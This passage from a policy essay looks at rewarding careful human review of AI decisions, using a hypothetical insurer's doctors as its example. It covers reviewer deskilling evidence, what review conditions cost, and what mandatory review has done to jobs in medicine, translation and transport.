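Requiring human approval for a list of important actions is the easiest alternative to write into law, and a regulator can check the log for missing approvals. The reward should also require reviewers to pass a test of whether they catch deliberately planted errors, since a doctor can approve a refusal in 50 seconds whether an AI agent or an older system prepared it.

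Sampling fits a reward for results, such as a lower levy or premium, because it measures how many wrong decisions remain.

An AI reviewer may not meet a legal definition of human involvement, however well it performs. California's definition, for example, requires a person to analyse the output. Yet a law that protected a company whose people catch 14% of dangerous commands, but not one whose AI reviewer catches 89%, would be hard to defend on safety grounds. A legislature could accept an AI reviewer if it passes the same seeded-error test as a human reviewer, and if a named employee samples its approvals and can shut the agent down. The legislature should call this "tested automation" so that nobody mistakes it for human review.

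Whatever the reward is for, the regulator should appoint the auditor, because one chosen and paid by the insurer would have a reason to plant easy errors. The regulator should also keep the planted errors secret. The hip patient's doctor would then approve a single action, the refusal, with the physiotherapist's notes on the screen, and would not know which of that month's files the auditor had altered.

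## Whether supervisors keep their skill and judgement

A test with planted errors measures how many mistakes the hip patient's doctor catches this year, but not how many that doctor will catch in five years, or how many a new doctor who has never decided a case alone will catch.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper about people who monitor automated industrial plants. Engineers automate the parts of a job they understand well and leave operators the rest, which tends to be the hardest part. Operators must also take over when something unusual goes wrong. That takes more skill than routine operation, but they get less practice because the machine does the routine work. Bainbridge added that operators at the time had learned by running plants by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

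Like those first operators, the insurer's doctors learned to judge a patient's recovery before the AI arrived. Researchers could therefore find that the AI hasn't harmed these doctors' skill or judgement and still know little about how it will affect those who start next year.

### Losing a skill, never learning it, or not bothering to use it

An experienced doctor may lose the ability to judge a case unaided, and a newcomer may never acquire it. A doctor may also keep the ability but stop using it, for instance by skimming the physiotherapist's notes because the AI is usually right about them. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes lost skill as the simplest of these problems to treat, at least in principle, because the doctor can practise the skill again. A newcomer needs to be taught the skill, and a doctor who has stopped using it needs a reason to use it.

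| Effect | A study that could show it | What could mislead the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Losing a skill | Give a random half of experienced doctors the AI for months, then test everyone without it | Doctors who had the AI may be trying less hard |
| Never acquiring it | Have beginners learn with or without the AI, at random, then test everyone without it months later | A test on the same day may miss what people forget or pick up later |
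| Ceasing to use it | Repeat the unaided test with a strong reason to try, such as pay for right answers, and see whether the gap closes | Doctors may regain some skill during the test itself |

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, give the quantity to measure a name and a definition:

*skilling effect* = average result of people who had the AI until now and have just lost it − average result of people who never had it

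If doctors decide 84% of files correctly on their first day without the AI, and doctors who never had it decide 88% correctly, the skilling effect is −4 percentage points. Wang and Baiocchi propose starting and stopping the AI at random times that vary from person to person, while some people always have it and others never do. Comparing people who stop at different times would show whether the effect grows with longer use. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance they reviewed, only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they get used to the tool.

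A negative skilling effect could mean that people have lost the skill or that they have stopped trying, so the insurer would still need the paid test in the table's last row to tell which. The insurer's own computer logs won't help much because, as Fan (2026) argues in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, usage records show what people do with AI and not what they could do alone.

### Experienced doctors on days without the AI

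Most of the direct evidence on experienced professionals comes from colonoscopy. A doctor inspects the bowel with a camera for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer, and the AI marks suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, who had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. After the centres introduced AI, they used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop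 of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This was a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed over the same period. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose by almost three-quarters. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. Busier doctors may have looked for less time, and Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the time spent looking could have affected the detection rate considerably.

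With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations. This was also below the old rate, though the difference could be due to chance. The doctors may have become so much worse that the AI made up only half the loss, or something about those months may have lowered the rate both with and without AI.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects published objections to the study. One is that the number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly. This isn't very persuasive, because the number fell from 0.54 to 0.43, by about the same proportion as the detection rate, and the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. A better objection is that the doctors found as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as before.

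Sánchez searched for direct evidence on clinicians' skills after exposure to AI and found only the Polish study. At least two other studies of colonoscopy bear on the question, and neither found a loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 examinations by 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

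| Norwegian doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After allowing for differences between patients, the researchers found no detectable change in either group's performance from before the AI to afterwards. But the trial had no comparison group, and beginners normally improve over two years, so the inexperienced doctors may have missed some learning even though their results held steady. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Even for the experienced doctors, the figures are compatible with a fall of about 5 points, nearly as large as the Polish one.

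The other study, by Okumura and colleagues, followed doctors at a single centre for three years. According to an editorial about the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, the doctors' unaided detection rates did not decline, and those who had been good at finding adenomas before the AI was introduced got better. The research team included developers of the AI, and Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve over three years for reasons other than the AI.

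The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days and with it on others, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the AI is gone. Three months is a short time to forget a skill practised for 28 years, so if the Polish drop was real, the most likely explanation is that the doctors could still find adenomas but looked less carefully. A regulator could fix that more readily, since effort is easier to restore than skill, but it would make no difference to a patient whose adenoma was missed.

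### Learners with an AI beside them

The evidence of harm is stronger for people who are learning, because researchers can randomly assign them to use AI or not. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an experiment from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a software library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

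In Anthropic's summary, the AI group scored 50% on average and the others 67%, but the paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group didn't finish significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, a skill that reviewers of AI-written code need. Shen and Tamkin think the others learned more because they had to fix more errors.

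Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the AI. Seven programmers who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%, about the same as the people without AI. Four who had it write everything averaged 39%, and another four who relied on it to find and fix their errors averaged 24%. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the more able or curious ones may have been those who asked about concepts. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, and most participants had programmed for years and were new only to the library being tested.

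Experiments on students show a similar split. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some Turkish high-school students access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did better during practice than students without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam where they couldn't use it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) notes that a version designed to tutor instead of simply answering largely avoided this harm.

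*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which AI tutors built on good teaching practice taught students more than active classroom lessons did, and in which AI-written hints worked about as well as hints from human tutors. It also cites a meta-analysis of programming studies that found no significant effect of AI on learning. An OECD review, summarised in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), describes several studies in which people did better with generative AI but had no advantage, or did worse, when they lost access to it.

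A tool that reviews insurance claims is more like the ordinary chatbot than the tutor, because it is meant to get the claim decided and so gives the doctor a recommendation. A new doctor who learns the job by approving these recommendations is using the kind of AI that harmed the students. Some young professionals already notice the problem. One recruiter interviewed for *Resume-ing Control* (2026) said, "I cannot do my job without ChatGPT", though others had used AI to learn new skills.

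Many people misjudge their own unaided skill after using AI. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who had played a board game with AI advice later rated their unaided play more highly than people who had never had advice rated theirs, but they did not reliably play better. An insurer therefore can't rely on asking the doctors it insures whether they have kept their skill.

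### Able people who stop trying

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested how a few minutes of AI help affects people's later work without it. In their largest experiment, 585 adults who could already solve simple fraction problems worked through 11 more. About half could use GPT-5, which gave the answer to anyone who asked. The researchers then removed it without warning and set three more problems.

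People who had been given the AI solved 71% of these problems, while the others solved 77%. They also skipped slightly more, 10% against 7%, but that difference could easily be due to chance. An earlier experiment found larger gaps in both measures. That experiment probably exaggerated the gaps, because Liu and colleagues had excluded people who solved too few problems, and weak participants with AI could avoid exclusion by copying its answers.

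The harm was greatest among people who said they had used the AI mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. Again, people chose how to use the AI, so the way they used it may not explain the difference.

Ten minutes is too short a time for people to forget fractions. Some of the gap must come from missed practice, since the people without AI had just worked through 11 problems themselves. But some people skipped problems even though wrong answers carried no penalty, which suggests they had lost patience with working things out. Pay didn't depend on right answers, so the experiment can't show whether a good reason to try would have closed the gap.

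*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes a study in which people spent several weeks checking whether claims were true, a task closer to a reviewer's job. Over those weeks, their accuracy before getting AI help in each session didn't detectably improve, and their accuracy on new claims immediately after using the AI got worse. This looks more like people making less effort after getting help than like a steady loss of ability.

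### What autopilots did to pilots

Airline pilots have supervised automation for longer than almost anyone. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation switched off. Their hand flying was mostly still good, even though many said they rarely practised it. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation usually handles, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these tasks.

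A doctor's review of a claim is almost entirely thinking, so it resembles the part of flying that suffered. The finding about wandering minds also suggests that supervision may preserve some skill, but only if the supervisor pays attention, though this is only a correlation among 16 pilots.

In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew stalled the plane, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators found that the two pilots at the controls had never been trained to fly by hand at high altitude when the speed readings were unreliable. The crash is the standard warning about lost flying skills, but the pilots lacked this skill because they had never been taught it.

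Aviation responded with compulsory practice. American airline pilots must make three take-offs and landings every 90 days and pass regular simulator checks, and regulators now require training in recovering from a stall. The World Economic Forum opinion article *The oversight paradox* proposes something similar for office workers, with institutions responsible for ensuring regular practice without AI rather than leaving it to individuals. Pilots' practice is easier to justify because they must deal with a failure in flight immediately. If the insurer's AI fails, the insurer can usually delay a decision, though a patient in a nursing facility may not be able to wait long.

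### Which kinds of supervision give practice

Supervision doesn't preserve a skill unless the supervisor has to use it. A doctor who spends 50 seconds on a file practises reading a one-paragraph summary and pressing a button. A doctor who decides before seeing the AI's answer practises the whole judgement on every file, and learns something whenever the AI disagrees and turns out to be right. In the kidney trial, working in this order also protected doctors from wrong suggestions, but the trial didn't follow them over time. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, also recommends making a first attempt before getting any help, but didn't test this. In that study, people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't asked, but those who asked may have been weaker to begin with.

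The Polish study gives reason not to rely on regular unaided work, the most obvious remedy. After AI was introduced, the doctors still did 47% of their examinations without it, far more than any insurer is likely to allow, yet their detection rate apparently fell. If they had stopped looking carefully, more unaided days would not have helped unless someone had also measured their results on those days and told them.

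Rotation, in which doctors spend part of the year in a department that doesn't use the AI, might work better because it resembles the last phase of the Norwegian trial. Doctors have to rely on their own skill when they won't have the AI back the next day. But the trial did not compare rotation with anything else, and trials that do are hard to find.

Maier and colleagues ran one of the few direct tests of a protective measure. They had 704 people practise fractions and then take a test without AI. Most practised with an AI assistant that would explain the method or, if asked, give the full answer. Some of these people were regularly told how much help they had requested and what this meant for their skill. Some could earn points for relying on the AI less: ten for a right answer without AI or with only general guidance, five after seeing an intermediate step and one after the full answer.

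The feedback cut the odds of asking for a full answer by 53% and raised the odds of a right answer in the test by 51%. If half the test answers would have been right without feedback, about 60% would be right with it. There was no evidence that the points changed either outcome. Points are a weak incentive, and a cash bonus might do more. But regulators who plan to pay for effort should note that only feedback on people's own behaviour had a detectable effect here. The practice lasted minutes, so nobody knows whether doctors would still read such feedback after years of receiving it.

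### Conditions for a reward, and what they would cost

The hypothetical insurer's 100,000 claims a year, at ten minutes each, keep about ten doctors busy. The table shows the cost of their time at $36 an hour, as in the earlier examples, and at a more realistic $180.

| Condition | Cost at $36 an hour | Cost at $180 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| In 5% of claims, hide the AI's answer until the doctor has decided | $30,000 a year | $150,000 a year |
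| Test every doctor on 100 old files a year without AI | $6,000 a year | $30,000 a year |
| Move every doctor to work without AI for one month a year | Up to $50,000 a year | Up to $250,000 a year |
| Have each new doctor decide 500 files before using the AI | $3,000 per doctor | $15,000 per doctor |

Most of these figures are upper limits. Hiding the AI's answer would cost an insurer little if its doctors already review carefully, because they would spend about ten minutes on a claim with or without it. An insurer whose doctors take 50 seconds would pay almost the full amount.

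Withholding the AI's answer on a sample of claims is the best value, because the regulator needs such a sample anyway to learn how often the doctors err without the AI. The yearly test also checks for decline, and its results don't depend on how hard that year's claims are. If the doctors get about 90% of files right, a test of 1,000 files can detect a fall of about 3 percentage points in the team's accuracy from one year to the next. For one doctor tested on 100 files, only a fall of more than 8 points could be distinguished from chance. The regulator should therefore judge the insurer by the team's score, and the insurer should give each doctor their own results as feedback.

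Suppose that without these two measures the doctors' catch rate would fall from 60% to 50%. The AI makes 4,000 errors a year, so 400 more would reach patients and cause $2 million of harm. At $180 an hour, the measures cost $180,000 a year, which is worth paying if they have at least a 9% chance of preventing the fall. But the insurer pays for only 5% of the harm, or $100,000, so it would refuse to spend $180,000 even if the measures were certain to work. This is a better argument for a reward than most, because ordinary liability gives the insurer too little reason to maintain a skill that mainly benefits its patients and its doctors' next employers.

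The condition should be that supervisors pass the unaided test, and the insurer should choose how they maintain their skill. A rule that counted hours of practice would repeat the mistake of counting approvals, and the evidence doesn't yet favour one method strongly enough to write it into law. A regulator could learn more by having insurers start different methods at different, randomly chosen times, much as Wang and Baiocchi propose for the AI itself.

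If the AI becomes much better than the doctors, it may no longer be worth keeping every reviewer in practice. But some doctors must still be able to judge cases without the AI, because the independent panels that measure its errors depend on them. A regulator could pay a small group to keep deciding cases unaided, which would cost far less than retraining every reviewer each year. At first it could recruit doctors who learned the work before the AI arrived, but once they retired it would have to train their successors itself.

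## Whether supervision preserves jobs

Suppose that before the hypothetical insurer adopted the AI, its doctors decided all 100,000 claims a year and spent 30 minutes on each. If each doctor worked 1,650 hours a year, that work required about 30 doctors.

| | Time per claim | Hours a year | Full-time jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors decide without AI | 30 minutes | 50,000 | 30 |
| Careful review of the AI | 10 minutes | 16,700 | 10 |
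| Nominal review of the AI | 50 seconds | 1,400 | 0.8 |

A reward that moves the insurer from nominal to careful review therefore adds about nine jobs, but 20 of the original 30 still disappear. A reward for nominal review saves less than one job, because one doctor spending 50 seconds on each file could approve the whole year's claims with time left over.

More claims could make up the loss. DG Trésor, the French Treasury's economics department, says AI can replace workers whose tasks it automates, but can also make workers more productive, which raises demand for them. To keep all 30 doctors employed, the insurer would need 300,000 claims a year with careful review, or 3.6 million with nominal review. Cheaper review doesn't make more people need treatment. But the insurer might start requiring advance approval for more treatments, which would create work for reviewers by giving patients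 more refusals to contest.

New tasks could help too, but checking the supervision creates few jobs. Re-examining 5,000 files a year at ten minutes each would take an auditor about 830 hours, or half a full-time job.

### AI that assists and AI that replaces

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed American evidence, using payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. It ranks occupations by how many of their tasks language models can do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment has not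 fallen.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also grouped occupations by how people in them use Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Employment of young workers fell where people mostly hand tasks over to the AI (automation), but held steady or grew where people mostly work through tasks with it (complementary use). Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in automation. Among those aged 41 to 49, it was about 2 points higher for each standard deviation increase in complementary use.

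This doesn't show that keeping a human in the loop keeps people employed, because supervision doesn't fit neatly on the complementary side. The hip patient's doctor receives a finished recommendation and approves it, which looks much more like handing a task over. Someone who drafts a letter and asks Claude to criticise it is using AI in a complementary way, but in that case the AI is checking the human.

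The 19% gap may also have other causes. Exposed jobs employ more graduates, and when Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the shortfall in the most exposed fifth falls from about 18 points to 9. Also accounting for interest rates and remote work leaves 8 points, which could be due to chance. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT was released. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the gap.

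French data show a similar pattern in hiring. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports a study of more than 1,500 occupations by the Banque de France and the business school HEC. Since November 2022, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 have fallen by 28.3% in the occupations most exposed to AI and 7.5% in the least exposed. The Banque de France's own summary, *Generative AI*, adds that fewer contracts have been ending, and that firms that use AI intensively do not employ significantly more or fewer people than other firms. Hiring may therefore have fallen partly because fewer people left and needed replacing, but young people looking for a first job still face fewer openings. Larger losses may yet come, since the roughly 7,000 French firms that Genre and Parpais surveyed in early 2026 expected AI to reduce employment moderately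 over the next three years.

Statistics Canada, by contrast, saw "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased departures, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). The monthly hiring rate for workers aged 15 to 29 fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in the jobs where AI could most easily replace them, which is the reverse of what we would expect if AI were causing the decline. This age group is much wider than the American one, so including students and shop assistants could mask a fall among recent graduates. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, adds that tariffs, immigration and the pandemic's aftermath all affected youth hiring at the same time.

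The Bank of Canada looked at unemployed people instead. It found that since 2019, those from occupations highly exposed to AI have had more trouble finding work than those from less exposed ones, although workers in both lose or leave jobs at about the same rate. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) reports the same for the United States since late 2022. Paying companies not to dismiss reviewers would not address most of this difficulty, because it seems to come from jobs that companies never advertise.

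One would expect replacement to show first in call centres. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts the world's call-centre workforce 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, after eight consecutive quarters of year-on-year decline. In the middle-income countries it covers, only 10.8% of the call-centre workers who moved to other work went into technical support, customer success or software and data jobs, where median pay was 7–13% higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay.

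Yet the Philippine outsourcing industry is still growing and employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). That industry includes much more than call centres. The decline Revelio Labs measured also began in high-income countries, so some of the work may have moved to cheaper countries before any of it was automated. Rogelberg, in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, quotes an economist at the investment firm Apollo who thinks AI is fuelling the offshore industry's expansion.

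Whether jobs survive will depend a good deal on cost. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues, 2026) collects industry price guides that put an Indian call-centre agent at 8 to 20 rupees a minute and a managed voice AI at 4 to 9. Ravindran and colleagues write that the agent costs four or five times as much, but these ranges suggest about twice. They also cite a forecast by the research firm Gartner that by 2030 generative AI will cost more than $3 for each customer problem it resolves, which is more than many offshore agents cost. If so, some call-centre jobs would survive without any reward for human supervision. Others have already come back because automated service was bad, a reversal they associate with the payments company Klarna.

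None of these studies isolates the effect of a legal requirement to supervise AI. They compare occupations, age groups or firms that use more and less AI, and few of the workers covered had jobs that the law reserved for humans.

A scoring scheme from a Santander research lab suggests how such a requirement might affect a company's decision. In *When Not to Automate*, Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026) rate a role on how far automating it would risk lost know-how, weaker resilience, regulatory trouble and reduced public trust. They give a British loan approver 0.85 out of 1 for regulatory exposure, partly because they assume that human review is mandatory. Any score of 0.70 or more changes the recommendation from "automate" to "AI executes, human supervises". In another example, a loan passes through five equally long steps and the law requires a person at one of them, so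 four-fifths of the work is still automated. The examples are stylised and the thresholds are the lab's own, but as with the insurer, the duty preserves a supervisor's post while most of the original work disappears.

### Radiology

In 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Mousa (2025) reported in the magazine Works in Progress that American radiology programmes offered a record 1,208 training places in 2025. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015, and hospitals had trouble filling vacancies.

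Law and liability partly explain why radiology kept growing while adopting hundreds of AI products. American federal rules require a qualified doctor to interpret every mammogram. Medicare generally pays for a doctor's reading of a scan, and a hospital that let software report alone would have no radiologist to share the blame for a missed cancer. Someone who wants to reward supervision can point to radiology as an example.

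But radiology would probably have grown anyway. Doctors order more scans every year, and in one study that Mousa cites, radiologists spent only 36% of their time reading images. Much of the software also checked for only one thing at a time, such as a stroke. A legal requirement for a human reader saves no jobs while hospitals still need radiologists, but it would start to matter once AI could read most scans alone.

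Even then, supervision would preserve only some of the work. In the Swedish mammography trial, at least one radiologist still read every image, yet the reading workload fell by 44%. Because radiologists were in short supply, they had plenty of other work to do, which may not be true of other professions.

Studying places that drop the review requirement would be a better test of whether it preserves jobs than collecting more years of national totals. In 2022, the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for software that reports on healthy chest X-rays without a radiologist. Researchers could compare radiologists' hours and pay at hospitals that adopted the software with those at similar hospitals that did not, but such comparisons are hard to find.

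### Translation

Translators have moved much further toward reviewing machine output. Many now do post-editing, which means correcting a machine's draft instead of translating from the original, though for most texts no law requires a person to be involved.

Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025) compared American local labour markets where Google Translate use grew quickly with those where it grew slowly. Translator employment grew about 0.7 percentage points less for each extra percentage point of use. They estimate that this led to about 28,000 fewer new translation jobs from 2010 to 2023, though the number of translators still rose. As with the young workers in the payroll data, the loss was mostly jobs that were never created, and most of it came before chatbots became good translators.

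Pay is harder to measure because so many translators are freelance. In a January 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, 36% of translators said they had already lost work to generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced the value of their income. Translators who were struggling may have been more likely to respond.

Post-editing can lower translators' incomes even if they keep their clients. Suppose a translator produces 2,500 words a day at 12 cents a word and earns $300. An agency then offers her 6 cents a word to correct machine output. At 4,000 words a day, she earns $240. The agency pays half as much per word and needs about three translators instead of five for the same volume. If she skims and gets through 6,000 words, she earns $360. Paying by the word therefore rewards nominal review, as did Cigna's scorecards, which ranked its doctors by speed.

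In 2024 the US health department issued a rule that comes close to the kind of mandate at issue. It requires a qualified human translator to review a machine translation when, for example, the text is critical to a patient's rights or accuracy is essential. A discharge letter for a patient who reads only Spanish would surely count. Nobody seems to have measured whether the rule created work for translators, reduced it by making hospitals comfortable with machine drafts, or had no effect because hospitals ignored it.

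### Attendants, firemen and second drivers

Laws outside AI have required human workers for much longer. New Jersey, for example, has banned drivers from filling their own tanks since 1949. Basker, Foster and Klimek (2017) found that self-service petrol stations employed about a quarter fewer attendants per pump than full-service ones, so such a ban preserves jobs. Johnson and Romeo (2000) found that the bans in New Jersey and Oregon also raised the price of petrol by a few cents a gallon. If a station sells 1.5 million gallons a year and the ban adds 4 cents a gallon, its customers pay an extra $60,000 a year for perhaps one or two more attendants. Supporters cited the risk of fire, but drivers in the other states have filled their own tanks for decades, and Oregon ended its ban in 2023.

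Steam locomotives needed firemen to shovel coal. Under a 1937 union agreement, American railways also kept firemen on diesels, which burn no coal, and unions defended the job on the grounds that a second person helped keep watch. In 1963, a federal arbitration board let the railways abolish about 90% of firemen's posts in freight and yard service, but firemen with at least ten years' service could generally stay. Letting long-serving workers stay is a more honest way to protect them than claiming the job is still necessary, because the protection ends when the last of them retires.

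Bitzan and Keeler (2003) estimated that removing the caboose (the wagon at the back of a freight train) and the crew who rode in it reduced a typical large American railway's costs by 5–8%. Deregulation had made railways compete, so they passed some of the savings on to customers as lower freight rates.

The effect of crew rules on safety is much less clear. In 2013, a runaway oil train killed 47 people in the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic after its only crew member had parked it for the night. When the US Federal Railroad Administration proposed a minimum of two crew members in 2016, it conceded that it had no reliable statistics on whether one-person crews were more or less safe than larger ones. It withdrew the proposal in 2019 and adopted a similar rule, with exceptions, in 2024. Because most American freight trains already had two people on board, the rule mainly protects existing jobs,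 and researchers have few one-person trains to compare with two-person ones.

In 1981, a presidential task force concluded that a third person in the cockpit would not make new airliners safer. Flight engineers' jobs gradually disappeared, and flying continued to get safer, though for many other reasons.

Driverless vehicles have revived the argument. California's governor vetoed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a trained person on board heavy autonomous trucks. The Teamsters union supported the bills partly to protect drivers' jobs. Ravindran and colleagues list India's rule that a driver must keep "effective control" of a vehicle as an example of regulation preserving a job, but they give no figures for employment or pay. Safety drivers' jobs can at least be counted, but having a safety driver did not prevent Uber's fatal crash in Arizona.

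### The argument over mandatory review

Unions have reasons beyond saving jobs to want human review. Khan reports that labour advocates see human-in-the-loop laws as a vital protection against job losses, and also stress that front-line workers notice things the data leave out. Several such laws have passed with support from patients' and consumers' groups. Washington State, for instance, now requires a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a healthcare benefit. Khan also sees union contracts as templates, because their negotiators know how the work is done. A contract could set a minimum review time for each file, which California's privacy agency declined to do.

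Some of labour's own allies distrust the idea. The researchers Sarah Fox and Samantha Shorey use the term "augmentation-washing" for describing technology as a help to workers when it makes their work worse. Khan asks whether the human in the loop is another case of this, since a worker can keep the job while losing skill, authority and eventually pay. The criticism fits the post-editing translator and the hip patient's doctor, who once decided whether people were ready to go home and now has 50 seconds to agree with a prediction. So far it fits radiologists badly, who were scarce and kept their authority over the diagnosis.

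Economists object that consumers pay for jobs protected in this way. A rule that only a licensed person may approve a decision works much like an occupational licence. A 2015 White House review of licensing research reported that stricter licensing usually raised prices, by 3–16% in the studies it cited, and improved quality in only two of 12. Such rules can also keep some products from reaching consumers at all. Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu (2019) found that when eBay introduced machine translation, exports through the site to the affected countries rose by 10.9%. If the law had required a human translator to check each listing, few sellers of a $15 phone case would have had their listings translated.

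The objection is weakest where review prevents expensive mistakes. In the insurer example, careful review costs an extra $550,000, a small fraction of the harm it prevents, so the nine extra jobs have no net cost.

It becomes much stronger as the AI improves. At an error rate of 0.1%, careful review costs $300,000 more than the harm it prevents, and that money pays only for ten jobs, at $30,000 each. If the reviewers are doctors who earn $180 an hour instead of $36, each job costs about $270,000. Some voters might pay $30,000 a year to keep a clerk employed in a town with no other office work, but there seems little reason to pay $270,000 to keep a doctor at an insurer instead of treating patients.

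### Attributing a saved job to the reward

A regulator who rewards supervision in order to save jobs has to estimate how many jobs would exist without the reward. The usual method compares changes in two groups:

*jobs preserved* = (rewarded insurers' staff after − before) − (other insurers' staff after − before)

Suppose insurers with the reward and insurers without it both start with 30 doctors for every 100,000 claims. Two years later, those with the reward have 12 and the others have 9. The reward preserved three jobs per 100,000 claims, though the companies will report 12. If the reward refunds 10% of the 12 doctors' wages at $36 an hour, it costs about $71,000 a year, or $24,000 for each job it preserved. Dividing by all 12 jobs would give only a quarter of that cost per job.

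The comparison is fair only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without the reward. Insurers that apply for a reward probably meant to keep their doctors anyway. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note the same problem in studies that compare firms using AI with firms that don't, along with poor measurement and firms' tendency to act in advance. For example, an insurer that expects a reward next year might delay hiring until it can claim for the new staff.

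Assigning insurers' start dates by lottery would avoid most of this. The United States also offers a natural comparison, because the same companies often administer both state-regulated plans and the self-funded employer plans that ERISA shields from state rules. If a state rewarded careful review, researchers could compare doctors' hours per claim on the two kinds of plan, as long as the companies recorded those hours separately. They would have to check whether doctors who reviewed claims for both kinds of plan changed their habits on both.

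The records would need to start at least a year before anyone announced the reward, and to include:

- hours spent reviewing, with the number of claims, because job titles survive long after the work has gone
- new hires by age, since that is where the American and French losses appear
- pay and type of contract, including outside and overseas firms, so that an insurer can't count a reviewer it moved from a supplier's payroll to its own
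- the version of the AI and its error rate, to separate the effect of the reward from that of a better system
- where reviewers came from and where they went afterwards

Insurers hold all of this information except the last item, which a tax authority could supply by tracking former reviewers' earnings. Without that item, the regulator would count a job as lost when a doctor left to run a clinic, and as saved when the insurer hired a doctor away from the hip patient's nursing facility.
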